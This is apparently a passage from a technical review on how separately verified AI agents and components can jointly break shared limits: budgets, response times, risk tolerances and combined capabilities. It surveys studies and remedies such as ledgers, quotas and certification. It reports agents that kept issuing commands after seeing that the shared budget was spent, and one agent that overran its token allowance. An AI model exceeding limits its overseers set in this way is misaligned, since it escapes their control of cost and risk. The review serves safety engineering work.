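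Engineers can establish a₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ b₂ separately for each provider and reuse the results in other contracts, but they can't establish b₁ + b₂ ≤ B this way. If both bounds were €1,200, each provider could stay within its own bound while the family paid €2,400. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that separately verified modules stay correct when combined, provided that running one module doesn't change another in ways its proof excluded. They state explicitly that this theorem doesn't cover the step from correct records to safety, which concerns the contract as a whole.

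The bounds b₁ and b₂ can change as the agent works, so it can use more of one provider and less of the other, as a project does with a central reserve. The records must also include money the agent has committed but not yet spent. The Airlock registers each payment instruction before sending it and keeps the entry even if the provider doesn't reply, because the provider may still charge the account later.

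If others can also draw on the account, Ciliberto and colleagues advise reserving enough margin to cover every withdrawal the others are allowed to make. Suppose two agents have separate contracts with budgets of €2,000 each, and both use an account that holds €3,000. Without a reserve, both agents can obey their contracts and still overdraw the account. If each contract instead reserves €2,000 for the other agent, each agent can spend only €1,000, and €1,000 stays unused. The reserves prevent the dangerous kind of margin stacking but cause the wasteful kind. Budgets of €1,500 each would avoid both, but whoever sets them has to see both contracts. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract.

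Xiao and colleagues take a simpler approach, in which a program watches an agent's actions and blocks any that would permanently violate a contract. The program also counts cumulative quantities, such as how many times the agent has used a tool, so a contract can limit totals as well as single actions. But each counter covers only one session, so two agents in separate sessions would need a shared counter for a shared limit. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards combining agents' contracts.

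### Capabilities that become dangerous together

Spera's theorem that safety is non-compositional concerns what agents can do rather than how much of something they use. A *capability hypergraph* consists of a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule (S, T) pairs two sets of capabilities and means that an agent with everything in S can also obtain everything in T. Unlike an ordinary graph, which can only link one capability to another, a hypergraph can require several at once. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent can find the best combination of prices only if it has the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

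A program can work out what a set of capabilities leads to by applying every rule whose requirements are present, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of the original one. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof needs just three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and the rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), where f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe, because the rule requires both capabilities. Together, the agents have both and obtain f. For instance, u₁ might be access to patients' records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the hospital, and f the ability to leak the records.

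Spera admits that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and computer scientists knew of similar effects, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents.

To see how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that involve several tools, from two public collections. In 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other), at least one step required several capabilities together. A program identified the dependencies in the first collection, and two people who checked a sample of the records largely agreed with each other. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more collections but had no results from them yet.

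The 42.6% measures how often capabilities combine, whether or not the combination does harm. Most joint requirements are harmless, like the price search, and Spera notes that the figures don't show that any safety incident occurred. But the figures do suggest that a developer who considers tools one at a time will misjudge what many agents can do.

In margin stacking, by contrast, the components' claims on the margin add up and no new capability appears. If two generators overload a cable, lowering each one's limit by a few kilowatts can solve the problem, but an agent's access to the records can't be reduced slightly in the same way. Money and time also get used up, whereas Spera's capabilities remain available once an agent has them.

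Testing components in pairs isn't enough for either problem. Three 40 kW generators overload a 100 kW cable, although any two are safe. Similarly, a forbidden capability may require something from each of three agents.

### When component checks are enough

Spera concludes that validating components individually gives an architecture no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully engineers design them. This conclusion is broader than what the theorem proves. A rule that no agent in the hospital may send messages outside would make every combination of agents safe, and an inspector could check it one agent at a time. Component checks are enough if whoever wrote the limits accounted for the combinations.

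The theorem does rule out the more common practice of each team proving its own component safe by a standard that doesn't mention the others. Contracts offer no protection either if the engineers leave the joint limit out of the system's specification. Both results therefore support writing down the joint property and proving it from the component limits.

A joint check may take very little computation. For times and budgets, it is an addition and a comparison. For capabilities, a program can pool everything the agents have and compute one closure, which Spera shows takes time proportional to the size of the hypergraph. A dangerous set of capabilities is *minimal* if removing any one of them makes it safe. By Spera's definitions, checking whether a set is a minimal dangerous one takes only one closure for the whole set and one more for each capability in it, although Spera states that this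 problem is computationally hard. Listing all such sets could still take very long, because there may be a huge number of them.

Knowing what to check is harder. Engineers can include a shared limit in a contract only if they know the components share it, and they can forbid a combination of tools only if they have foreseen what it makes possible. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording every assumption behind a guarantee, along with the person or company responsible for that assumption. In their example record, the parties accept the risk that the definition of safety doesn't cover everything they wanted to protect.

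### What this requires of a guaranteed-safe AI system

A guaranteed-safe AI system combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and each must account for margin stacking. ScenicProver already has small-scale counterparts of all three: a program that generates driving situations, a set of contracts, and software that checks proofs and combines the evidence.

The world model has to include the quantity that the components share, which for the vehicle is the total response time. Whether it also needs to include the correlations between modules depends on how tight the modules' limits are. If each module is limited to 100 ms, the worst-case total stays within the allowed response time, so the correlations make no difference.

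With limits of 120 ms, the relationships between the modules' times matter a great deal. Suppose the world model gives each module the bell curve used earlier, with an average of 80 ms, but doesn't specify how the five times are related. If they are independent, 0.04% of responses are late. If the delays combine in the worst way, the total reaches 500 ms on about 17% of images. Both cases fit the same five curves, so a verifier given only the curves can't guarantee on-time responses for much more than 83% of images. Developers who want the looser limits that statistical stacking allows therefore have to specify in the world model how the modules' times vary together.

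The specification has to limit the total. If the system consists of agents with different tools, the specification also has to name the capabilities that no combination of agents may have.

Finally, the verifier has to check each component and also check that the components' guarantees together keep the system within its limit. ScenicProver does this and records the proofs, tests and assumptions behind each result, so a reader can see that the figure for the braking system depends on an assumption about the brakes.

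Writing the proofs is becoming easier. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time, while an AI coding tool wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. The researchers could rely on the AI's proofs because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove directly from the contracts and has a separate program check the proofs. If the contracts had an error, such as a missing limit on the total, the statements would have it too, and the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong property.

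## Experiments with AI agents that draw on one shared limit

Contracts rule out margin stacking only if somebody writes down the limit on the total and checks the components against it. Three studies from 2026 examine what happens when nobody does, and compare ways of protecting the total. The limits shared by their agents and components are a maximum number of commands, a travel budget and a company's tolerance for losses.

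### Two valid spends that exceed the budget

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that agents checking only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and neither has spent anything. If each tries to spend 6, both checks allow it because 6 is less than 10, and the agents spend 12 in total.

The same thing can happen with two or more agents and any budget B. If the others spend nothing, an agent can spend up to B without exceeding the budget. A check that has no information about the other agents' spending, and never blocks spending that fits within the budget, must therefore let its agent spend all of B. Two agents with such checks can then spend 2B in total.

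An independent check can protect the budget if it sometimes refuses an amount that would have fit within it. Each agent then has a quota, which is a component limit, and the total stays within the limit if the quotas add up to no more than the budget. With quotas of 5 each, the two agents can't use more than 10, but an agent that needs 6 can't get it, even if the other needs nothing. Heng accepts quotas as a remedy, so the theorem applies only to agents that are each free to use the whole budget.

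Showing every agent the running total doesn't fully solve the problem either, because both agents may read a total of zero at the same moment and then each spend 6. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and record the new spend in a single step that no other spend can interrupt.

### A team with 20 commands to share

Heng tested the idea on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of AI agents with different roles. In one task, a planner wrote a plan, an executor ran commands and a verifier checked the result. All three used the same language model and shared a limit of 20 commands. The team made five attempts under each arrangement.

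| Arrangement | Attempts over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| No running total | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Agents can see the running total | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every attempt |
| Quotas: executor 14, verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Seeing the running total lowered the agents' median from 70 commands to 29. Three agents starting a command at the same moment could overshoot the limit by at most two, so with a median of 29, they seem to have kept going after they could see that the budget was used up.

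When the software enforced the limit, it refused between 1 and 32 further commands per attempt. The refusals didn't noticeably harm the work. Graders gave teams under the enforced limit an average of 0.874 out of 1 for partial progress, compared with 0.860 for teams without a running total. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but that isn't comparable with the 0.874 because Heng had removed an approval step that teams under the enforced limit still had to pass.

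Five attempts with one model on one task is a small sample. A method that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting through five attempts without a failure. The sample size matters more for the running total, where 4 failures out of 5 and 5 out of 5 are practically the same result, than for the enforced limit, where the software refuses any command after the 20th.

Enforcement works only if the software counts the same thing as the graders. In an earlier round of 27 runs on three tasks, enforcement made no difference because the software counted entries in an internal record while the graders counted something else. Heng later found that teams had issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

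The agents' overuse of commands isn't margin stacking in the strict sense, because nobody had divided the 20 commands into individual limits. The experiment is better evidence about remedies than about how often verified components exceed a shared limit.

### Three travel components and one spending cap

The travel assistant that Dev and colleagues studied meets the strict definition because its itinerary planner, budget planner and packing component each follow their own rules, and none is faulty. Two of the three already run in a commercial app.

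The researchers created 2,728 requests for 88 trips, of which 2,640 had a budget. Because prices were uncertain, a plan *fails* if it has more than a 10% chance of exceeding the traveller's budget. The budgets ranged from 0.7 to 2 times the trip's *floor*, the lowest budget for which the researchers' own system could find an acceptable plan.

When the components ran one after another, 51% of all requests ended in a plan that broke a shared limit. That figure includes requests whose budgets were too low for any acceptable plan. Among budgeted requests for which an acceptable plan existed, 20.7% ended in a plan that broke a shared limit. At the 90th percentile of total cost, half of these plans were more than 5% over the cap, and the worst was 47% over.

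Nearly all the failures occurred when budgets were tight. With the cap set at the floor, 67% of plans failed, but only 4.5% failed with a cap 25% higher. In an earlier study, 83 people chose their own budgets, typically about one and a half times the floor. If the requests had followed that pattern, 5.2% would have broken a limit.

Dev and colleagues' remedy is a *joint check*, which estimates the total cost of the trip before and after each component makes its decision:

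1. A program draws 2,000 sets of prices from a single cost model, in which flights, hotels and tickets tend to become expensive together.
2. For each set it adds up the whole trip, using estimates for anything the components haven't decided yet. It then finds the total that 90% of the sets stay below.
3. If this total is within the cap, the next component makes its decision as usual.
4. If it isn't, the program plans the itinerary and the budget together. It tries cheaper attractions, lower-ranked itineraries and cheaper combinations of flights and hotels. Packing still runs separately, because it spends no money.

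Staying within the cap can make a trip much less attractive. For a three-day trip to Virginia Beach with a $1,789 cap, the separate components chose a plan that cost $1,838 at the 90% level and scored 0.58 out of 1 for quality. The best plan within the cap scored 0.19. An exhaustive search over the same components found no better plan within the cap, so eliminating the $49 overrun meant losing most of the plan's quality.

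### One margin for the total

The joint check needs a margin for uncertain prices, and Dev and colleagues tried several ways of calculating it. When they treated the prices as independent, 92% of the released plans failed. If prices were independent, a cheap flight would often offset an expensive hotel, but in the cost model high demand raises both prices.

Giving each cost item its own 90% bound and adding the bounds had the opposite effect. No released plan failed, but only 30% of requests received a plan, compared with 60% under a single bound on the total. About 40% of the budgets were below the floor, so the single bound allowed a plan for nearly every request that could have one. The separate bounds ruled out about half of those possible trips, for the same reason that adding 90% quantiles can overstate the vehicle's response time.

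A fixed split was also unreliable. The researchers reserved a share of the cap for attractions and gave the rest to the budget planner. For caps between the floor and 10% above it, reserving 5% for attractions led to failure in 1% of requests, and reserving 30% led to failure in 43%. A designer who knows the right split in advance can use it safely, but the right split varies from trip to trip.

### Plans that end up just below the cap

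In the first version of the system, every plan passed the joint check. Dev and colleagues then recalculated the costs with 100,000 new sets of prices, and 22% of the released plans failed. The optimiser's curse explains these failures. The system had compared many plans on the same 2,000 sets of prices and tended to pick plans that those particular prices favoured.

Plans failed only when their estimated cost was within 2% of the cap. The failure rate was 81% for plans within 0.5% of the cap and 21% for those between 0.5% and 2% below it.

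The researchers therefore added *certification*, a second test on 2,000 sets of prices that played no part in choosing the plan. A plan passes if it exceeds the cap in at most 177 of them, or 8.85%. This threshold is stricter than 10% so that a plan whose true chance of overspending is above 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a plan doesn't pass, the system tries a cheaper one. With certification, the recalculation found no failures among the released plans, and every request that could have a plan still received one.

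When a plan fails certification and the system looks for another that passes, it starts to select on the second set of prices too, so the 5% no longer strictly applies. This made no difference in the travel tests, but in artificial systems with up to 20 components, up to 8% of certified plans failed, all of them narrowly. Adding a further margin of 1% removed these failures.

A simple margin also worked well without certification. When the researchers raised every estimated total by 2%, no plans failed and no request lost its plan. They chose the 2% on half of the cities and tested it on the other half. A 5% margin was too large, because it reduced the share of requests with a plan from 60% to 50%. With certification, nobody has to find the right margin first. Raising the required probability from 90% to 95% didn't help, because the system then chose plans just inside the stricter limit and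 25% of them failed.

Dev and colleagues also gave the planning task to three language models. Each model could use the components as tools, along with a tool that calculated the chance that a plan would exceed the cap. The table compares the models with the other methods on the same 260 requests. An acceptable plan was possible for 180 of them.

| Planner | Valid plan when one exists | Released plans that fail on cost | Median time |
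|---|---|---|---|
| Joint check with certification | 100% | 0% | 2.4 s |
| Components one after another | 72% | 43% | 0.7 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 18% | 77 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 19% | 84 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61% | 30% | 278 s |

In another version, software checked each plan and returned it to the model for up to three revisions. Between 15% and 28% of the plans still failed on cost, because the software used the same 2,000 sets of prices as the models' own tool and so passed plans that the models had adjusted to fit those prices.

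These failures were much smaller than the ones from running the components separately. Among the plans that broke the limit, the median chance of overspending was 10.3%, and 96% were within one percentage point of the permitted 10%, a difference no traveller would notice. Even with access to the total, the models used nearly all the risk they were allowed, and 54% of their plans had a true chance of overspending between 9% and 11%. One would expect the same of a designer with an active constraint. This clustering matters more than the failures themselves because it leaves almost no room for a wrong estimate.

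When the researchers applied certification to the models' finished plans, it rejected 54–67% of those with a budget. Only 32–41% of the feasible requests would then have received a valid plan. This probably understates the models' ability, because they had no chance to revise a rejected plan. Some of their other errors were unrelated to stacking: 8–13% of the plans broke an itinerary rule, such as one about opening hours.

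Fresh price samples don't protect against a wrong cost model, because certification draws them from the same model. If real prices vary 25% more than the model assumes, only 0.7% of the certified plans meet the 90% requirement. Most travellers could still stay within their caps, since on a bell curve, a plan with exactly a 10% chance of exceeding its cap would have a chance of about 15% after the spread grew by a quarter. But the error affects nearly all the plans, because nearly all of them rely on the same small margin. With a split that reserved 30% of the cap for attractions, 60% of the plans met the requirement, but only because the split left part of the money unspent.

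The size of the real error is unknown because the cost model uses synthetic prices and nobody bought any of the trips. The researchers compared the synthetic prices with public sources.

### A price signal that reaches every buyer

The travel components exceed the cap because each spends without regard to the others. A common signal can also make a fleet of agents all spend at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. If a purchase goes wrong, the company can usually recover about three quarters of the price, so an average order puts a quarter of its price at risk. The company is willing to put a total of $250,000 at risk per trading day.

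With the simulation's settings, the fleet places about 24 orders in the quiet part of the day, typically for around $15,000 each. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy. For a twentieth of the day, each agent is a hundred times as likely to place an order as before, which adds about 125 orders.

Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its tolerance on all 300 simulated days, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the tolerance. The company stayed within its tolerance with ten agents, but its exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

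The growth is proportional to the number of agents. Each agent adds about 5% of the tolerance on average, so about 21 agents use it up. Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 for every fleet size, although a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would presumably accept more risk than one with ten. The factor of 48 therefore illustrates what happens when a company adds agents without revisiting the total, and it isn't a forecast of losses.

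The simulated agents are also much simpler than real ones. They use no language model and buy at random with given probabilities. To support the assumption that real agents respond alike, Mohammadi examined records from τ-bench, a public test in which AI agents deal with customers. In 165 tasks attempted at least three times, the task largely determined which outside action the agents took, such as a payment or a refund. This is good evidence that agents in the same situation tend to act alike, but it doesn't show how often a single signal puts a whole fleet in the same situation.

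### A ledger that reserves before the purchase

Mohammadi's remedy is a *ledger*, a shared account kept by software outside the agents. Before an agent places an order, the software calculates a charge equal to the loss that the order will stay below in 95% of cases, which is 52% of the price here. It then adds the charge to everything already reserved or spent. If the total is within the budget, the software reserves the charge and lets the order proceed. Otherwise, it refuses the order. The reservation becomes a permanent entry when the order is completed, or is released if the order is cancelled. The software checks the budget and reserves the charge in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last of the budget.

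With this ledger and a budget of $250,000, the company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 simulated days. The ledger has to act before the purchase. Mohammadi also tried an automatic stop that halted all buying once the observed losses reached the tolerance. The exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the stop received loss data immediately, but reached 2.2 times the tolerance when the data was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted.

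The ledger achieved this safety by refusing purchases. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of those during the rush. Once the budget was used up, even routine orders had to wait until the next day. When a separate authority could approve up to 50 extra purchases, 93% of the orders after the rush went through, but this put another $75,000 at risk. The authority recorded this as an exception to the budget.

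The ledger also left about half of the tolerance unused. It charged 52% of each price, but the average loss was 25%, so a full ledger meant an actual exposure of about 48% of the tolerance. This is the wasteful kind of margin stacking, in which every order has its own safety allowance. Doubling the ledger's budget would raise the average exposure to about 96% of the tolerance, but random variation would then push exposure over the tolerance on 33% of days.

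The spare half may be needed, because the charges are calculated as if losses were independent. If the event that triggers the rush also makes orders harder to recover, the losses rise together. Mohammadi tested this by reducing the recoverable share from 75% to 25% during the rush. The company then exceeded its tolerance on 59% of days, even though the ledger total stayed within budget. At a charge of 52%, a budget of $250,000 admits up to $481,000 worth of orders, and a 75% loss on that amount is $361,000.

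The software could raise its charges when it detects a rush, but it would have to do so almost immediately. In the simulation, a delay lasting a tenth of the rush still led to excess losses on 39% of days, and a delay of a fifth was no better than not detecting the rush. The ledger reliably keeps the sum of the charges within the limit, but that protects the company only if the charges are high enough.

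At half the correct charge, the company exceeded its tolerance on 32% of days without any warning from the ledger. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which a manager would notice quickly. Mohammadi therefore recommends setting charges too high when the correct charge is uncertain.

### Sub-budgets that add up

A large team may be easier to manage if each group has its own budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a rule for this that they call conservation. A coordinating agent receives a budget and divides it among worker agents, and the sub-budgets may not add up to more than the coordinator received. Workers can divide their shares further under the same rule. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve. When workers finish, whatever they haven't used returns to a common pool:

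available = reserve + (b₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − c₂) + …

Here bⱼ is the sub-budget of a worker that has finished and cⱼ is the amount it used. Suppose a team has 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and that providers charge for. The coordinator keeps 10,000 in the pool and gives three workers 30,000 each. If the first worker uses 20,000, its unused 10,000 raises the pool to 20,000, which the other two can draw on.

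Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. They report no violations of conservation, but this result covers the budgets that the coordinator handed out, not the tokens that the agents used. One agent with a sub-budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens used by a request to a language model only after the request finishes, so it can block the next request but can't stop a large one already in progress.

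The excess of 16,000 tokens would have exceeded the recommended reserve of 10–15%, which is 10,000 to 15,000 of that team's 100,000 tokens. The team may still have stayed within its total if the other agents used less than their shares. To guarantee the total, the software would have to treat each request as a claim and start it only if the agent had enough tokens left for the most the request could use. Developers can limit that maximum by capping the length of the model's answer.

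Software can also check, before any agent starts, that the agents' shares don't add up to more than the limit. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) do this for six resources at once, including tokens, time and retries, in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*. In their example, a coordinator with 100 calls gives 50 to a researcher, 15 to a programmer and 35 to a tester. This division passes the check, but it leaves no calls for the coordinator itself and no margin if an agent exceeds its share.

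Talluri and colleagues' proof that the whole team stays within its budget assumes that every use of a tool has a fixed, known cost. Ye and Tan's runaway agent shows why this is a strong assumption for language models. If costs vary at random, the team is guaranteed to stay within budget only on average. Talluri and colleagues tested their system on a stand-in for real programming tasks, so it is unclear how often agents in real projects would break the assumption.

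### Choosing between the remedies

All four remedies compare a total with the system limit, but at different times. Quotas and sub-budgets set the total in advance, a ledger is used to check it before each draw on the limit, and joint planning accounts for it while the components are still choosing what to do.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Total within the limit if every agent keeps to its quota | Agents can't use one another's spare share | Somebody can predict each agent's needs and enforce the quotas |
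| Common ledger | Recorded charges never exceed the limit | Refusals once the budget is used up; every spend needs the ledger's approval | All spending passes through the ledger, and charges cover the real costs |
| Conserved sub-budgets | Allocated amounts never exceed the budget above them | A reserve, and work to reallocate unused shares | No single step costs more than the agent has left |
| Joint planning | Chosen plan stays within the limit with a required probability | More computation and a shared cost model | The cost model is right, and the components can offer alternatives |

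Quotas are the simplest choice when each agent's needs are predictable. The agents don't have to communicate while they work, and a quota still holds if the connection to a central ledger fails. The team on TeamBench did well with quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier. But Dev and colleagues' fixed splits did badly because the right share for attractions differed between trips.

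A ledger adapts to unpredicted needs, but it favours whichever agent asks first. Suppose the vehicle's five modules drew their time from a ledger of 500 ms. The first four could take 120 ms each, as their verified limits allow, and leave 20 ms for the module that issues the braking command, which normally needs 80 ms. To prevent this, the ledger would have to reserve time for the later modules from the start. Dev and colleagues' joint check does something similar by including estimates for the components that haven't decided yet.

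Joint planning can also change the early decisions so that the later ones fit within the limit. The travel assistant needed only modest extra work because it planned jointly only when the budget was tight. It made about half as many component calls as a system that always planned jointly. It took less work to let the components run separately, check the total at the end and replan only if it was too high. With certification, this method also kept every released plan within its limit, and it was just as fast when budgets were comfortable. It suits plans, which are easy to discard, but not payments or other irreversible actions.

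Keeping the total within its limit doesn't ensure that the agents finish their task. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) derives conditions under which a team of agents will reach agreement before its tokens run out, assuming that every agent takes part in every round and that messages arrive without delay. Most tasks have no such guarantee. A ledger for the travel assistant could approve the flights and the museum tickets and then refuse the hotel, leaving the traveller within budget but without a place to stay. Planning all parts of the trip together makes this less likely, and a ledger can then check the actual prices as the assistant books. The assistant should book the parts it can cancel first, so that it can still change the plan if the last price is too high.
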